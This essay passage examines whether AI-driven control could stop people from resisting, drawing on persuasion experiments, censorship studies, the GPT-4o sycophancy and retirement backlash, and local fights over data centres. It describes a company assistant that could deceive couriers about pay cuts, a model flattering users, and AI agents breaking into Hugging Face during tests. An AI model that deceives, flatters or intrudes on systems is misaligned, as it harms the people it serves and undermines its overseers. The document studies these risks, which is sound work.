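These cases therefore can't show that people would resist a system without those features. The Henan case comes closer, because officials used personal data to act on selected individuals. They failed partly because the people they chose already shared a grievance and were talking to one another, and partly because each victim could see the signal officials used and compare it with others'.

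### The protests that did not happen

We know about Kyiv, Zhengzhou and Urumqi because control failed there. Suppose a government faces 1,000 situations that could each grow into a national protest, and stops 990 of them from doing so. Newspapers and history books would cover the ten protests that happened, with little record of the rest. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that control always fails, although it succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

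Even in China, small protests are common. King and colleagues cite a Chinese sociologist's estimate of 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. The government has been much better at keeping protests from merging than at preventing them, and national movements like the one in November 2022 have been very rare since 1989.

The best studies avoid part of this problem by measuring what control removed or prevented. King and colleagues recorded posts before the censors deleted them, and Beraja and colleagues estimated how much unrest the weather would have produced without that control. Both found that control worked, though far from perfectly. But they measured deleted posts and mostly local unrest, so we can't tell from either study how many national protests the government has prevented.

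Outsiders may also never hear about some of a government's mistakes, such as a concession that officials made quietly to end a dispute, which would make control look more effective than it is. This bias is unlikely to outweigh the first one for large protests, which are hard to hide. The known failures are good evidence that a government can miscalculate, but very weak evidence of how often it does. If the officials in Zhengzhou had made the depositors' trains appear to be sold out, the depositors might have blamed the holiday season, and nobody would have counted the case.

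## Persuasion that could stop a grievance from forming

The officials in Zhengzhou tried only to stop angry depositors from travelling. A controller with a persuasive enough AI could target the anger itself. Suppose a delivery company cuts its couriers' pay and runs the AI assistant they talk to every day. The assistant could convince a courier that orders have fallen and nobody is to blame. If he blamed the company anyway, it could persuade him that a strike would fail. Or it could reassure him so readily that he never thought to check his payslips.

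An AI that could do one of these things might be bad at the others. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure beliefs and opinions. A few measure action, but in those the researchers were trying to produce action rather than prevent it. The best evidence on whether people seek out unwelcome information comes from an experiment in Beijing that involved no AI.

### Changing what people believe

AI systems can already change opinions more effectively than skilled people can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) showed this in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't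 told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, and it beat every group:

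| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mostly from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

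The effects faded, however. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, small enough to be due to chance. A company could not rely on one conversation to end a grievance that would otherwise last for years. Its assistant would have to keep returning to the subject, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

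AI can also weaken people's belief that somebody is to blame. A conspiracy theory resembles a grievance because it blames powerful people for what has gone wrong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. After three rounds of conversation, their belief had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and it had not recovered two months later.

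In those conversations, the AI used facts to argue against conspiracy theories, most of them false. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 of them true. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. The AI did not reduce their belief, though there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports tests of what made such conversations work. The effect persisted when participants knew the AI was trying to persuade them, when its replies were half as long, and when they read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts or evidence.

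An honest assistant would therefore struggle to talk a courier out of a true complaint, but a dishonest one might manage it, given how well false claims worked in the policy discussions. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a later study in which Costello and others used AI to make people believe conspiracy theories.

Few participants in any of these experiments could check a claim about national policy or a secret plot against their own experience, but a courier knows what he earned last month. It would probably be easier to deceive him about why his pay had fallen than about how much. A lie about the cause might be enough to prevent a grievance, because he would not have one if he believed that nobody had caused the loss.

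### Does it help to know the listener?

Tufekci's comparison with sweets at the supermarket till assumed that a system gains power over people by finding each person's weakness. The largest test gives this idea little support. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and another group of colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain. Giving the models personal information about their listeners, or training them to use it, increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Training them further in persuasion, or just telling them to use plenty of facts, made much more difference. In the United States that same year, Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that messages an AI had tailored to the reader persuaded people no better than generic ones.

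Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political party. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without them, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

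The British study was far larger, so its estimate is more reliable. The results may also be compatible. A debater who can make only a few points gains from knowing which ones will appeal to the listener, but a model that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may include an appealing one without knowing anything about the person. Both studies used only a few facts about each participant. An assistant that had read years of someone's messages might do better, but we can't estimate how much better from these experiments.

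An AI can tailor a conversation without such a file. Costello's participants explained their reasons for believing a theory, and the AI responded to those reasons. A courier who complained to his AI assistant would likewise tell it what to argue against.

If personal data adds little to persuasion, a controller could make much the same claims to everybody, but that would make it easier for people to organize resistance. A thousand couriers who had all been told that orders were falling could compare how busy they had been to check the claim. A system that gave each courier a different explanation would be harder to catch, much as personalized prices are, but some of the explanations might be less convincing.

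### Persuading people to act, or not to

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, without revealing this aim. The conversations took about seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the first experiment, people whom the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

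Some petitions demanded that the government protect trees, let asylum seekers work or help poor families with more than two children. One opposed facial recognition. The experiments therefore measured how well AI can mobilize people, often against official policy. The results are at least as encouraging for a couriers' union, which needs people to act, as for a company that wants to control couriers and needs them to do nothing.

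The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between an approach's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. These comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but other results also suggest that opinion and action respond to different things. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies, which included asking people to plan when they would act and to imagine regretting not acting, raised signing by 23.7 points.

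The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already agreed with it. A company that won over undecided couriers might still face a strike by the angry ones, who would be the easiest for an organizer's AI to mobilize.

The AI in the June study was also good at getting people to act. In the study's fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation made a detectable difference to what they gave.

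No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can make people with a grievance less willing to protest, complain or organize. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the argument that AI could prevent resistance by persuasion depends on that ability. The nearest result comes from Costello and colleagues, who asked participants whether they would join a protest in support of a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who had discussed the theory with an AI were slightly less willing, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Few participants had wanted to protest before the experiment, so their willingness could not have fallen much.

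The same participants did become more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory. This might matter more to a movement than a small change in willingness to protest, because a courier who unfollowed the strike organizers would be less likely to hear about the strike.

Filling the gap would take very large samples, because protest is rare. If 2 per cent of people would otherwise join a demonstration and an AI reduced that by a fifth, to 1.6 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 17,000 people in each group, by the formula used for the price comparisons. Complaints would be easier to study because more people complain. A company could also run the test on its own customers without publishing the results.

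Discouraging action may be easier than encouraging it, because most people do nothing unless somebody gives them a reason to act. But a controller would have to work out what to say. The coordination models suggest telling people that few others will turn up, while *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) suggests telling them that many will. It reports an experiment with more than 1,500 adults in Germany's four largest cities, shortly before the climate protests of 20 September 2019, and presents evidence that they treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own. Davide Cantoni and colleagues had found the same among students in Hong Kong before a 2016 march. Students who learned that more of their fellow students planned to march than they had expected became less likely to go.

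So an assistant might keep people away from a march by telling them it would be huge. The same message could make a strike more likely, because workers are more willing to strike when they expect others to join. An AI that misjudged the kind of protest could end up increasing turnout.

### People who do not look

People can also remain unaware of a harm because they never look for information about it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports an 18-month experiment involving 1,800 university students in Beijing, in which the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students free tools for getting around China's internet censorship. Nearly half of the students offered the tools never used them, and almost none of those who used them spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

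Fear does not seem to explain this, because a little encouragement changed it. For four months, some students received newsletters about foreign websites, then news quizzes with small cash prizes. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading blocked sites after the prizes stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how useful uncensored news would be to them.

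The news made the students more pessimistic about the economy, less satisfied with the government and more likely to want changes in China's institutions. They also became more likely to plan to study abroad, but not to protest. Learning about a harm gave them a reason to leave, which each student could do alone, but it did not solve the problem of coordinating a protest.

The knowledge also didn't spread far. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what would happen if many more students had free access. Without encouragement, too few would read the news for censorship to lose its effect. If every student also received encouragement, enough of them would read and talk about the news to inform the whole student population.

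These students had grown up with censorship, so the experiment shows that people can lack curiosity even when information is easy to get, not that AI could make them incurious. An AI assistant might do so if people came to rely on its answers and stopped reading anything else. A courier who asks why his pay has fallen and gets a plausible reply at once has less reason to look further. But four months of newsletters and quizzes undid much of the Beijing students' indifference, which should worry a controller. A union could try the same thing by offering couriers a small prize for checking their payslips.

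### Getting people to listen

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to talk to an AI for several minutes, but most people who see a political message can scroll past it. If only 1 per cent of couriers took part in conversations that moved them by 13 points, the average courier's opinion would move by 0.13 points. A much weaker message that moved every courier by half a point would move the average more.

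*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) addresses this problem by recruiting people through Meta advertisements, with and without payment, alongside ordinary survey experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it when they warn that such conversations may be hard to arrange at scale outside a paid survey. They think the main obstacle to AI persuading people to act may be getting their attention, since even the weakest strategy worked on those who stayed to talk.

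That obstacle is serious for a political campaign, but much less so for a company whose assistant people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. They come with their own questions, some about politics, so the company does not need to find or pay them. Even slight changes to its answers could reach more people than any campaign, although we don't know how much influence an occasional slanted answer would have.

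### Rivals with the same tools

The couriers' union could have a persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. But even if both sides can use the best systems, the companies that build them could favour one side by deciding which positions users can generate arguments for.

A model could also decline to help people organize. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a test for this. The test pairs requests for help organizing a peaceful protest, petition, boycott or strike with requests of the same length for help with research or writing that one person does alone. It also varies the country and whether the request supports or opposes the government. An outsider could run the test on any model that the public can use. Organizers could then avoid the models that refused,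 as long as others were available.

AI can also help organizers and governments imitate public opinion. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method it calls cyborg propaganda. An organizer sends an instruction to thousands of supporters through an app, an AI writes a different post for each of them in that person's own style, and they publish the posts from their own accounts. Because the accounts belong to real people and no two posts are the same, neither readers nor detection software can easily tell that the posts are coordinated.

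Kunst and colleagues cannot say whether this would reduce citizens to mouthpieces or let them combine their influence, as a union does. Governments have similar technology. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates propaganda, including in campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020. If either side used such tools widely, people who hide their discontent would learn less from a public complaint, because they might suspect that an app had written it.

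Rulers with cheap persuasion also might not use it to make everybody content. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and may want different policies in future. The elite bears a cost for shifting public opinion, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose 70 per cent of people support the policy the elite wants this year, but there is an even chance that next year the elite will want the opposite policy and need to bring that support down to 50 per cent. Let the cost of a shift be the square of its size in points. If the elite waits, it has an even chance of needing a 20-point shift, which costs 400, so its expected cost is 200. If it lowers support by about 7 points now, it pays about 44 and leaves about 13 points for next year. That second shift would cost about 178, and the elite has an even chance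 of needing it, so making its own policy less popular now reduces its total expected cost to about 133.

In this model, a single elite either leaves opinion alone or pushes it closer to an even split, and it does so faster when persuasion is cheaper. If two rival elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to build majorities that the other would find expensive to overturn, which can make the public more united. The model has no data behind it and deals with majorities, not protests. But it gives a reason to doubt that persuasive AI would leave a government with no opponents, since an evenly split public includes many people who dislike what the government is doing.

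### When people find out

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, told members that some of them had been arguing with AI. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

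Members were furious. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then abandoned their plan to publish. In an early draft, they had claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that guessing personal details helped only slightly.

Although the conversations were separate and some were personalized, everyone who used the forum could object to the deception, including people who had never read one of the comments. But nobody on the forum had uncovered it. The researchers told the moderators after the experiment was over. A company or government doing the same thing would have no reason to disclose it, so someone would have to leak it, as happened with GoLaxy.

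A controller could avoid this risk by persuading people openly. Participants in *Just the Facts* changed their minds even when they knew what the AI was trying to do, so an assistant that openly gave the company's side of a pay dispute might still persuade couriers. But the finding may not apply to them, because the participants were discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI that had nothing to gain from their answer, while couriers would be discussing their own pay with an assistant owned by the company that had cut it.

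## Whether AI control creates its own rallying points

A company that shapes people's lives with AI also has to update its models, house its computers and prevent accidents. People can organize over any of these without noticing that a price or a lie was tailored to them, so the opposing view, that people could still resist capable AI control, is most likely to be right here. Today's AI is too limited to settle the question, but people have already organized to bring back a chatbot, to keep data centres out of their towns and, in much smaller numbers, to stop AI itself.

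### When everyone depends on the same model

A system that treats every person differently may still be a single system, with faults that affect everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one decision-maker using it alone.

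Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with, and they measure it as a ratio:

H = share of people who get a bad result everywhere ÷ share expected if the decisions were unrelated

Suppose five employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, the chance that all five would reject a given applicant would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, so about 31 people would get no interview. If all five used the same software with the same settings, they would reject the same 500 people, about 16 times as many (H = 16). Real employers fall between these extremes, partly because human recruiters often agree too.

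Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components have this effect by training models on loan and census records to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their accuracy was almost identical. The results were mixed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared foundation model overlapped less in their failures than models trained from scratch. These were all laboratory tests, so they don't measure how much failures overlap in real hiring.

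In the census data, the failures fell repeatedly on the same individuals but hardly clustered by race, so the people a shared model fails may have no existing organization or identity in common. A woman turned down by five employers has letters from five companies, and nothing in them shows that the rejections have a common cause. A shared model can make a harm much worse without making it easier to notice. The people affected are more likely to come together when the model changes for all of them on the same day.

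### Two reversals at OpenAI

OpenAI made two such changes to ChatGPT in 2025 and backed down within days both times. On 24 and 25 April it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI didn't announce the release because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

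OpenAI had first tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which can favour agreeable answers.

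A person may enjoy hearing that her idea is brilliant until she sees that the model gives everybody the same praise. Comparing responses probably helped expose a fault that individual ratings had missed, which supports the opposing view. But the flattery was also very crude, and milder flattery might have gone unnoticed. A company that wanted to avoid comparisons could also give different people different versions of the model, as companies already do in tests.

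On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people were protesting online within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work and other practical purposes.

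Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent demanded rights or a say in the company's decisions, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", 16 made such demands. This fits Jedlička's point about reactance to a threatened freedom, though 31 posts are too few to establish much.

The campaign also addressed changes that reached people one at a time. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might move conversations about emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they covered changes in the model's behaviour as well as its removal. People brought together by a sudden change may be quicker to recognize a later one that reaches them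 at different times.

However, these people were defending an AI system. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If capable AI control worked through an assistant that people loved, some of the most determined protesters might defend the controller.

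### Data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, large warehouses full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water. However personalized the software is, everyone in a town with a data centre sees the same building and can go to the same planning meeting.

Opponents blocked $18 billion of data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States. In roughly the next three months, it counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed. These totals depend on the values developers announce, and some of the delayed projects may have had other problems too. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts by November 2026, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*.

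Public opinion on data centres changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a September 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly split. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that by August 2026 the same pollster found 75 per cent opposed having one in their community. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had already reacted that April, removing every council member who was seeking re-election after the council approved a $6 billion data centre, according to California Insider's *AI data centers top of mind for voters as midterms approach*.

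At the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures concerning data centres, ranging from advisory votes to outright bans. Voters went against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals.

Opponents won these votes by wide margins, but in small places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted 265,967 votes across 47 measures, or fewer than 6,000 per measure, with 77 per cent in favour of restrictions. Opponents also chose many of the places, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Capital B, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026), which people are most likely to start where they expect to win. Opponents can therefore organize and win locally, but these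 results overstate the support restrictions would get in a national vote.

### Did data centres decide the midterms?

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had held for many years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new projects. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat.

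Many commentators concluded that Republicans lost the election because of data centres. They relied heavily on an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a major factor. But voters often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name. Voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, as Nazzaro and Frazin acknowledge in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

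About two-thirds of the people who called the issue major or crucial in the NBC poll were Democrats, many of whom would presumably have voted for their party anyway. Trish, in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, adds that analysts need to know the positions of losing candidates as well as winning ones. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a national halt to construction, but without knowing how many supporters of a halt lost, we can tell little about whether the position helped.

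Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that the data centre issue probably did not flip many votes. This seems right on the evidence so far. Republicans lost ground widely, including in contests where data centres were not prominent, so other causes must have contributed. A better test would compare swings between places with a proposed data centre and similar places without one.

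Politicians changed their behaviour without waiting for such a test. In 2025 Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. An internal Republican memo about the Ohio race described data centres as an "anchor" around the party's candidate's neck, and warned that politicians across the country would avoid the issue if he lost. Shares in AI companies fell after the results. Trish argues that the story that the election was about data centres will affect politics whether or not it is accurate, which is an example of the Thomas theorem.

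### Power bills or AI?

It is less clear that people were objecting to AI's influence over them. In a Gallup poll in spring 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed data centres, and 72 per cent cited worries about the environment or their quality of life. The researcher behind an Ohio poll said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* that fears about electricity bills and the grid were common in cities, suburbs and farming areas.

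Electricity bills had already decided votes before opposition to data centres became national news. In November 2025, Democrats in Georgia unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities, after Georgia Power had raised bills six times in two years. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) quotes a voter who said that more affordable pricing was "the main thing". Data centres were only one cause of the increases, along with grid repairs and protection against extreme weather.

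The grievance over data centers seems to go beyond bills, since President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). People might turn down a payment because they dislike AI, but also because they don't expect to receive it or because it would not stop the noise.

The CBS poll offers more direct evidence. A majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and they opposed having a data centre nearby, whereas those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Amanda Litman, who recruits Democratic candidates, told OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) that data centres were the most tangible representation of the threat people perceive from AI, including to their jobs. The poll cannot show which attitude came first. Someone whose power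 bill has doubled may come to dislike AI because of a nearby data centre.

Many people probably have mixed motives for opposing a data centre, which can become a focus for several worries at once. Someone who fears losing her job to AI can attend a hearing about a data centre but not one about that fear. But officials tend to respond to the stated grievance. Shortly before the election, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking states to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Even a strict version of that law would leave companies as free as before to use AI to set pay, screen tenants and answer questions. Projects may also move to another state, where residents would bear the noise while the same models served everyone.

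### Security incidents and small marches

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed soon after that its models had breached three organizations during tests. In the following months, OpenAI paused some training and shelved a planned release, and a senator began investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow its progress, and the head of OpenAI agreed.

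These incidents had dates, victims and well-known companies to blame, and they moved powerful people to act quickly. They were easy to discover because Hugging Face had the expertise to detect an intrusion and good reason to report it. A tenant whom a screening system wrongly marks down has neither. A careful controller would also try to avoid such accidents, although more of them seem likely in drift, where many companies compete. The main political result by the end of September was a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement between six technology companies and the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

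The incidents caused more alarm among specialists and legislators than protest among the public. Protests against AI itself have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. A march through the same part of London in February 2026, one of the largest of its kind, drew a few hundred. By comparison, thousands of Americans went to local government meetings in 2026 to speak against data centres.

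A planning meeting gives opponents a date, a place and a council that can refuse permission that evening. People who march against AI are asking several companies and governments to stop together, and each can answer that its rivals would carry on. The harm the marchers fear most is also in the future, so no single event has disrupted their daily lives.

Protests can succeed even with small crowds. The student protests in London in August 2020 also drew crowds in the hundreds, and ministers gave way, though they had other reasons to do so.

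### Why those in charge give way

Those in charge usually give way when they expect holding out to cost more than giving way. Suppose a company expects a protest to last ten weeks and cost it £1 million a week. If bringing back the old system would cost £4 million, the company saves money by giving way. If it has dismissed the people who ran the old system and would have to spend £30 million to replace them, it will wait for the protest to end, even if the crowd is just as large and angry. Protesters therefore need to raise the cost of holding out or reduce the cost of giving way.

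Voters can make officials less willing to hold out by removing some of them, as they did in Festus. The technology industry's spending did not protect it from voters in November 2026. An activist group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the elections, yet both of the candidates he preferred in Texas lost.

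AI control could weaken this leverage without abolishing elections. Persuasive systems might keep people from connecting a loss with a choice on the ballot. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that relied on AI companies for revenue and administration would have more to fear from those companies and less from its citizens. Voters can also act only through officials who have power over the system, and a town council's power to refuse a building does not let it change a model.

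Courts can force a government to stop harming people even when those people are unpopular, as Robodebt's victims were. Courts and Congress can also compel a company to hand over its records. After the midterms Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Automated systems can keep detailed logs, which might make it easier to prove what happened than when an official made the decision. But a plaintiff with complete records could still have no case if ten companies each contributed a little to the loss and each acted within the law.

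People have leverage over a company that harms them if they are its paying customers. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said it had earlier restored the model after feedback from some paying subscribers. Instacart also quickly dropped its price tests. But a rejected tenant lacks this leverage over the screening company, because the landlord pays for the service. Companies that sell AI to employers, landlords and governments can disappoint the people their systems judge without losing customers.

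Customers also need somewhere else to go. Lai found that few of the #Keep4o posts mentioned switching to another service. People thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, which gave them a strong reason to protest but made their threat to leave weak. In January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That could have been several hundred thousand people, and most users had no access to the model, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

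### When there is nothing to go back to

OpenAI could easily give way in both of its reversals because it still had the earlier model. Restoring the version from before the April update took about 24 hours. In 2020, ministers could similarly fall back on the teachers' grades. A fallback is probably the source of leverage that AI could weaken most, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 10,000 claims a day. A caseworker can decide 20, so the agency would need 500 caseworkers to replace it. If the agency has kept only 50 and turns the software off, they can decide 1,000 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a day. After 20 working days, 180,000 people are waiting for money. Because of that backlog, a minister who believed every complaint about the software might still refuse to turn it off.

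Turning the system off would also harm many people suddenly and at once, and the public would have someone obvious to blame, such as the protesters or the judge who ruled in their favour. So a system whose own harms are gradual and hard to trace could gain some protection from the four features, because the harm from shutting it down would have them. Users reacted strongly to losing GPT-4o, even though most could replace it with a newer model the same day, which suggests that people might strongly defend a system that paid their benefits.

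A government could prevent this by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators. That would be expensive, and officials would be tempted to cut those staff in any year when the software worked well. Competition between AI companies would also help if an agency could replace one supplier's model with another's, but switching suppliers would not help protesters who objected to automated decisions as such.

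### Leverage over construction

Those who expect AI to remain resistible can point out that the industry may depend less on human labour, but it still needs land, electricity, building permits and investment, all of which people can withhold. If Hinojosa carries out her promise, she could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centres, according to an estimate that Heatmap cites. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives a separate estimate that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. Governments can use such delays to demand other things, including limits on how companies use AI. The Week's *Data centers* reports *The Washington Post*'s view that voters wanted officials to use temporary halts as "leverage" for better terms.

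The people who gained this leverage had a data centre to oppose and a council to lobby. They did not need a strategist to explain the four features to them, and many did not need to know anything about how AI works. This is good evidence for the opposing view, because a company cannot stop a data centre from being a focal point by making its software more accurate, personal or persuasive. It could try to make the sites less objectionable by choosing remote land and generating its own power, and on the day after the election Musk posted that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

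But this leverage is mostly over new construction. A town that refuses a data centre does not affect models already running elsewhere, and a company that has built enough capacity can ignore the next town's refusal. Local governments are also less free to object once a project is under way. Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, was the only place where voters sided with the industry in November. A developer had already started on a data centre there, and local leaders persuaded voters that further restrictions would cost the town revenue.
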